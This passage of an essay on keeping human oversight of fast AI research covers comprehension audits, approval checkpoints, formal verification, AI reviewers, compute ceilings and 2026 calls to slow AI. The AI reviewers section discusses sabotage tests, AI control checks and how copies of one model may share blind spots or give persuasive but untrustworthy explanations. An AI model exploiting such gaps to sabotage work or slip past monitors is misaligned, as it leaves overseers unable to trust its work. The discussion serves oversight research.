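Bodkin and colleagues propose a "comprehension audit", which samples people's understanding instead of the work itself. Independent auditors choose a contribution, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and question the people responsible for it for up to about 90 minutes. Those people may use AI to find and display material but not to answer. For each important part of the design, code and process, at least one of them must be able to explain it. If nobody can, the company must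 stop releasing anything that depends on the contribution until the team has fixed the problem. Repeated failures lead to wider restrictions.

One contribution may include the work of hundreds of agents, so a single audit can cover a great deal. But a contribution passes only if someone understands the main parts of what the agents did, so the audits would in effect hold a company to the pace at which its staff can follow the work. Bodkin and colleagues intend this, since they regard approval without understanding as meaningless. A company in a race with others would have a strong reason to refuse the audits.

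Passing an audit gives some assurance that a person could have noticed an error, but it doesn't show that the work is correct. Scientists are regularly wrong about their own experiments, even when they understand them thoroughly.

### Approval at chosen points

Companies can also let AI systems work freely until they reach a decision that a person has to approve, such as starting a large training run or releasing a model. The number of approvals then depends on the number of such decisions, not on how much work happens between them. This suits actions that are hard to undo, such as releasing a model, because a company can't recall it from everyone who has copied it. Mistakes that are easier to fix, such as a bad line of code in a test program, can wait until someone finds them.

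Each approval covers more work as the systems get faster. If a manager approves a project once a week and the copies run at 50 times human speed, every approval covers almost a year of each copy's round-the-clock thinking. The manager can't read that much, so they will read a summary, probably written by the AI. This puts them in the position of Aguirre's slow executive, who decides based on whatever the staff chose to report.

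More frequent approvals would make each one smaller, but the copies would spend more time waiting. When a person takes an hour to decide, a copy at this speed loses the equivalent of 50 working hours. Companies will be tempted to ask for fewer approvals and step in only when something looks wrong. Bodkin and colleagues cite Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent, describing a future stage at which people monitor hundreds or thousands of agents "by exception". That works only if something reliably flags the exceptions.

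### When is checking cheaper than doing?

Some problems are hard to solve but easy to check. A completed sudoku takes a minute or two to verify, even if it took an hour to fill in. Finding two large prime numbers that multiply to a given number can be too hard for any computer, but a computer can check a proposed answer almost instantly by multiplying the two numbers.

Mathematical proofs can be made almost as easy to check. A mathematician or an AI writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, in which every step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A fairly small program then checks each step and rejects the proof if any step breaks a rule. It doesn't matter who wrote the proof, how quickly, or with what intentions. If people trust the small program, they need to read only the statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses.

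In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with proofs in Lean. A specialist who needed a week to check each manuscript would take about 14 years to check them all. A computer can check the Lean proofs much faster, so people can spend their time on the rest, which OpenAI warned might contain errors.

Even a verified proof needs some human attention. The checker confirms that the conclusion follows from the definitions, but a person still has to judge whether the definitions mean what they seem to mean and whether the theorem is of any interest. Similarly, a program can be proved to meet its specification only if someone has written one, and the specification has to include everything that matters. It is simple to write one for "this list is in alphabetical order", but nobody knows how to write one for "this model will be honest with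 its users".

| Work | What a person has to do to check it | Time compared with doing the work |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Read the theorem and its definitions | Very short |
| Faster version of a program | Run the tests and time it | Short, if the tests cover what matters |
| Change to a large program | Read the change and the code around it | Moderate |
| Experiment | Examine the data and perhaps repeat it | Long |
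| Choice of research direction | Wait to see what comes of it | Possibly longer than the work |

The entries are estimates, not measurements. They follow much the same order as the list of fields where speed helps an AI most, because a quick test of success helps both the AI while it works and the reviewer afterwards. This helps in mathematics, where results can often be tested quickly, but people will have most trouble checking the kinds of judgement about research that AI systems are now worst at making.

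Aguirre accepts that people might be able to control a superintelligence if they built it from formally verified parts, took extreme care and expanded its abilities gradually. He thinks this would require AI companies to reverse almost everything about how they work now. There is no specification against which to verify the billions of weights in today's language models.

### AI reviewers

The obvious way to keep up with a fast AI is to have another AI read its work. The company that He and colleagues studied already does this with most of its code. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, who writes that staff have no real choice but to have one copy of GPT-6 Astra read another's work.

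An AI reviewer can select which changes people should check. Suppose a system makes 10,000 changes, of which 200 are faulty. If people have time to read a tenth of them, chosen at random, they will see about 20 of the faulty ones. Now suppose an AI reviewer reads everything, flags 95% of the faulty changes and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. People then have 680 changes to read instead of 1,000, and 190 of those are faulty. If they judge the flagged changes correctly, they miss only ten faults. For ordinary mistakes, even a fairly unreliable AI reviewer could help people catch many more faults than they would by reading a small sample.

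The 95% figure is invented, and the case for AI review depends on knowing the real one. As He and colleagues note, researchers have only begun to evaluate automated reviewers. In their own study, developers didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, which is mildly encouraging but doesn't show how many faults the AI tools caught.

A company can measure how often a reviewer catches faults by planting some and counting how many it finds. Chan and colleagues propose a harder version, in which the company tells an AI to sabotage its research in secret and sees whether the usual checks catch it. The harder version is useful because a reviewer that is good at finding honest mistakes may be bad at finding faults that another AI has hidden well. But if the testers can't think of a certain kind of sabotage, they won't learn whether the reviewer would notice it.

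Adding reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. If two reviewers each miss a tenth of the faults, and their errors are unrelated, together they miss one in a hundred. If they are copies of the same model, they may overlook the same faults and still miss a tenth. When a model reviews work done by a copy of itself, any misunderstanding or bad goal that caused a fault in the work probably also affects the review. Using models from different developers would be safer, but those models learn from much of the same text, so their errors may be related too.

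AI control researchers try to design checks that would hold even if the model were deliberately working against them. Bodkin and colleagues report that some of these techniques are already used on agents, but that nobody has yet shown that they are sufficient for a powerful model. Researchers also study scalable oversight, which means finding ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, but Bodkin and colleagues know of no leading AI company that uses this research in production.

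An AI reviewer's explanations are poor grounds for trusting it, because a language model can easily write a convincing explanation. A second AI that vouches for the first would also need to be checked. Trust has to rest on results that people can confirm themselves, such as the reviewer's success at finding faults they planted, proofs that a simple program has checked, or a random sample of its verdicts that experts have checked by hand. These tests take human time, but a company has to repeat them for each new reviewer, not for each piece of work.

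## Could AI be slowed down, or decisions be prepared in advance?

Since people can't fully check most work done at high speed, some writers would rather slow the work than keep up with it. Governments could limit how fast AI systems run, or how soon each generation of systems helps to build the next. They could also accept the speed and make some decisions early, while there is still time to think about them. In 2026 AI companies began to slow their own progress, but so far they have delayed it only by weeks.

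### A ceiling on computation

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes two legal limits intended to stop AI from becoming too powerful and from operating too quickly. An AI model could use no more than 10^27 arithmetic operations to produce any output, including the operations used to train it, and no system could run at more than 10^20 operations per second. Companies would also have to report any model that uses more than 10^25 operations in total or 10^18 per second. About 1,000 H100 chips can reach 10^18 operations per second, so the 10^20 limit corresponds to roughly 100,000 chips.

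The total is harder to evade than it may seem, because it includes the operations a model uses to reason before it answers. If a developer trains a small model on a large model's output, the total also includes the operations that trained the large model.

Aguirre thinks governments could enforce the ceilings because so few companies make the hardware. One firm, ASML, builds the machines that etch AI chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of the chips. Each chip could hold a secret key for signing messages, much as phones do now. A cluster capable of more than 10^18 operations per second would need regular permission from a remote "governor" and would send it records of the computing done. The governor could check a chip's location by timing its signed replies. A reply within two milliseconds means the chip is at most 300 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light.

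The United States would first ask companies to stop any training run above the ceiling. It would then require them to register large runs, and negotiate with China and other chipmaking countries to set up an agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities.

### Would the ceiling slow a single copy?

The limit of 10^20 operations per second mainly restricts total throughput rather than the speed of each copy. By Erdil's figures, a leading model in 2024 needed up to 10^12 operations per token. A system at the limit could therefore produce 100 million tokens per second, far more than any single copy can write. The owner could divide that total among copies in different ways.

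| Speed of each copy, in tokens per second | Copies allowed at 10^20 operations per second | Copies below the reporting threshold of 10^18 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 million | 20,000 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 |

The company in *AI 2027* runs 300,000 copies of its AI, each writing 500 words, or about 670 tokens, per second. At 10^12 operations per token, this would be about twice the limit. The company could comply by halving the number of copies without slowing them down. Its supervisors would then have half as much to read, but each copy would still be 50 times faster than they are.

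Aguirre's definition also counts only computation that could have affected a given output. Copies that never exchange results would therefore seem to count separately, so a company could run many isolated groups of them, each below the ceiling. The rule would usefully limit how much thinking could go into one connected project, but not the total amount of work the company's staff had to check.

Aguirre does mention a more direct speed limit, in which chips could connect only to a short list of approved partners. This could work for large models. By Davies and colleagues' figures, Llama 3 405B would write about nine times more slowly on eight chips than on 128. But the limit would have much less effect on smaller models or on chips with faster memory, and developers couldn't train large models on such small groups of chips.

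### How long would a ceiling last?

More efficient software would gradually weaken any fixed ceiling. If the computing needed for a model of a given quality keeps falling threefold each year, then after two years a developer could get as much from 10^27 operations as from 9 × 10^27 today. To stay equally strict, the ceiling would have to fall a hundredfold in a little over four years, to the present reporting threshold.

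Aguirre cites a study in which the computing needed for a given performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, and concedes that at such a rate the limit would not be useful for very long. His agency could lower the limit as software improved. But chips are getting cheaper too, so a lower limit would apply to smaller and smaller clusters, perhaps eventually to single chips, and enforcement would become more intrusive.

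A ceiling might even make individual copies faster, by giving developers a stronger reason to build smaller models of equal ability.

*AI breakout time*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes an alternative to fixed limits on chips or training. Regulators would set the limit so that a skilled, well-funded team would always need at least a certain time to get from permitted AI to gravely dangerous AI, and would adjust it as methods improved. This targets what matters most, the time left to react. However, instead of just counting computing operations, regulators would have to forecast how quickly a team could make discoveries that nobody has made yet.

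### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

Amodei used to think that slowing AI made little sense. When people called for a pause in 2023, he writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of powerful ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026 he had changed his mind, because AI was speeding up the development of its successors and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He now believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

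His essay links to an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* and sets out three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as their employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and METR began work there in October.

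OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety. It later said the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a full halt as infeasible and undesirable but proposes a law to slow the most advanced development. Anthropic also delayed its own next model. It moved pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, from November to January at the earliest. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay. The company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Smaller research projects continued,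 according to UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*.

On the same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed an adjustable limit on how far an AI's intelligence may exceed that of people. A company would have to show that it could handle the risks of one level before moving to the next. UA.News reports that OpenAI suggested measuring intelligence by how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, but its chief scientist admitted that laboratories calculate this differently.

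The US government has not endorsed a slowdown. President Donald Trump said in late September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", and the Associated Press reported three days later that he had vowed never to "stifle" AI. He did sign a voluntary accord with six technology companies that calls for internal controls and outside auditors. Because the accord is not binding, the pace of AI development in early December 2026 still depended mostly on what each company chose to do.

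### How much time does a waiting period buy?

Amodei's most specific proposal is a waiting period. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could use a significantly more capable model for safety work but not to improve future models. An agency could extend the period. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day version.

The wait slows a speed explosion the way factories and training runs do, because it doesn't get shorter as the machines get faster. It also gives people a chance to test each model before it influences the next one. But the company can continue its research with the older model during the wait, so the research is delayed by less than the full wait. If the new model would have doubled the pace of research, a 14-day wait delays the research by seven days.

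In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 kilometres per hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Amodei is offering to slow down to 85 when the driver needs to stop. Häggström assumes that six more generations of Claude will follow once self-improvement takes off. If each wait adds seven days, the total delay is six weeks.

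A more detailed model gives similar results. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that 14-day waits would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and the longer estimates assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

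By the same model, Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the research continues. Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The model's estimate and Amodei's view can both be right, since a delay that barely changes when dangerous AI arrives can still make a company lose its lead.

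Amodei also wants regulators to be able to stop the training or use of models that exceed certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. He prefers this to limits on computing power but proposes no specific levels, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Compliance with such a limit would be easier to check than a model's ability or safety, but better software would make the limit less effective, as it would Aguirre's ceilings.

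None of these measures restricts how fast a finished model runs. Once the waiting period ends, a company may use as many copies as it can afford, at any speed.

### Rivals and delayed benefits

A company or country that slows down may let a less careful rival take the lead. Amodei estimates that American companies are 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, but he wants an extra year or two for safety work. The United States therefore probably can't gain all of that time on its own without losing its lead. It would need China to slow down too, or export controls on chips to widen the gap.

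Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years, so he puts more emphasis on an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the offer is serious. He would resume it only if negotiations failed, and then as slowly as the competition allowed. A pause would reduce the American lead even if China refused. Lifland also has to assume that each side could verify what the other was doing.

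Competing companies that agree to slow down may be acting as an illegal cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such coordination would be lawful, according to UA.News. A law that applied to every leading company would avoid this problem and also prevent one company from gaining by ignoring the rules.

Critics accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would protect it from competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok, quoted by UA.News, replies that companies usually capture regulation slowly and out of public view, and that business loses influence once an issue becomes politically important. Investors might also welcome a slowdown, since each new model costs more than the last. Opponents of a slowdown have interests too. Nvidia's chief executive sees no need to slow down, and his company sells the chips used to train new models. These motives are a reason to examine the details of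 a proposed law, but they don't show whether a slowdown would reduce the risk.

thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes a more basic criticism of Anthropic. The company stays near the front so that others will copy its safety practices, but this also pushes its competitors to develop powerful AI faster. If the practices they copy aren't good enough, the strategy may do more harm than good.

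Slowing down also delays the benefits of AI. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and a general delay to medical research would mean more deaths like his. IFP, a think tank, suggests deciding in advance which kinds of automated AI research would be dangerous. Companies that crossed the agreed thresholds would have to move people and chips to other work, such as running existing models and finding new uses for them. *How to pace the US frontier*, from AI Futures Project, includes the option of a temporary pause during which companies must use all their computing power to run models. Drug researchers could then have more AI help than before, but any discovery that needs a better model would have to wait.

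### A century in ten years

Slowing AI would give institutions more time, but they may still have too little. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, describes a world in which all the scientific, technological and political changes from 1925 to 2025 happen in ten years. People walk on the moon in mid-1929, less than four years after the first nonstop flight across the Pacific. The first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that with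 only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

If everything sped up equally, including people's thoughts, history would take the same course in less time. The danger comes from technology speeding up while people do not. To illustrate this, MacAskill and Moorhouse also imagine the century at its normal pace, but with everyone awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

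Some delays come from rules rather than from the speed of thought. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on a Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results were announced. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that one reason may have been a requirement to give at least 15 days' public notice. If technology moved ten times faster, a 15-day notice period would contain 150 days' worth of change at the current pace.

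The thought experiment assumes a tenfold speedup, and a smaller one would leave more time. But the examples show that a leader can have too little time to decide even when nothing thinks faster than a person.

### What to decide early

MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend preparing for only some problems. Early work is worth most when a problem will arrive before AI can help solve it, or when the chance to solve it will disappear. But if AI will soon be much better at finding drugs, for example, more searching by hand now will make little difference later.

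The chance for a deal between the United States and China, for example, could disappear. While neither knows who will build superintelligence first, both might agree to share the resulting power and wealth, because a country might prefer a guaranteed 20% to a 20% chance of everything. Once one of them has won, it no longer has a reason to share.

Other preparations take time that faster machines can't save. Treaties can take years to negotiate, officials need to learn about a technology before they can regulate it, and the people who hold power when AI accelerates may have taken office years before. The paper's proposals include:

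- Changing procurement and security rules so that civil servants can use the best AI models, and training them to do so.
- Building AI tools for forecasting, checking arguments and giving policy advice before governments urgently need them.
- Deciding what an AI should do when its instructions conflict, for example if a president orders something that may violate the constitution.
- Agreeing not to send spacecraft to settle other star systems until governments have decided how to share them.
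- Choosing a trigger that marks the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers.

The trigger would help governments respond to a series of small advances, none of which seems alarming by itself. But governments would need a reliable way to measure the trigger, and Anthropic's index of Claude's share of the company's research does not yet provide one.

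The paper also suggests that starting the acceleration earlier could make its fastest period more manageable. If researchers find the easy improvements in algorithms now, AI systems will have fewer left to find later. This approach conflicts with the calls to slow down now, and it would be a poor choice if the earlier progress brought dangerous systems before anyone knew how to control them.

### Rules that turn out to be wrong

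Rules made in advance may turn out to be wrong when they are needed. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that people in 1925 could not have foreseen many of the century's main challenges, even if they had tried hard. A treaty on future weapons written that year would probably have covered poison gas at length but omitted nuclear fission. A bad rule can also be worse than no rule if the institution that has to repeal it is slow.

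This objection is stronger against detailed rules than against decisions about who will act and how. A legislature can give an agency the power to stop a dangerous AI system, specify the evidence the agency needs and set a deadline for its decision, all without knowing which system will be dangerous in 2030. Aguirre's ceilings and Amodei's waiting period both leave room for such an agency to change the numbers.

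AI might also make institutions faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it to forecast the effects of policies, find agreements that human negotiators would miss and help verify that countries keep them. If so, officials could postpone more decisions until they knew the facts. But laws also need hearings, votes and public consent. According to Aguirre, the European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to entry into force. If AI could instantly do 60% of that work, such as research and drafting, the law would still take 1.4 years. If technology advanced at ten times the usual pace, it would make 14 years' worth of progress in that time.

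Officials also have to decide whether to trust the advice. An AI can write a thousand pages of policy analysis in minutes, but a minister who can't check it has the same problem as Aguirre's slow executive. Governments could start testing AI advisers now on questions whose answers will soon be known, so that officials have a track record to judge them by before a crisis.
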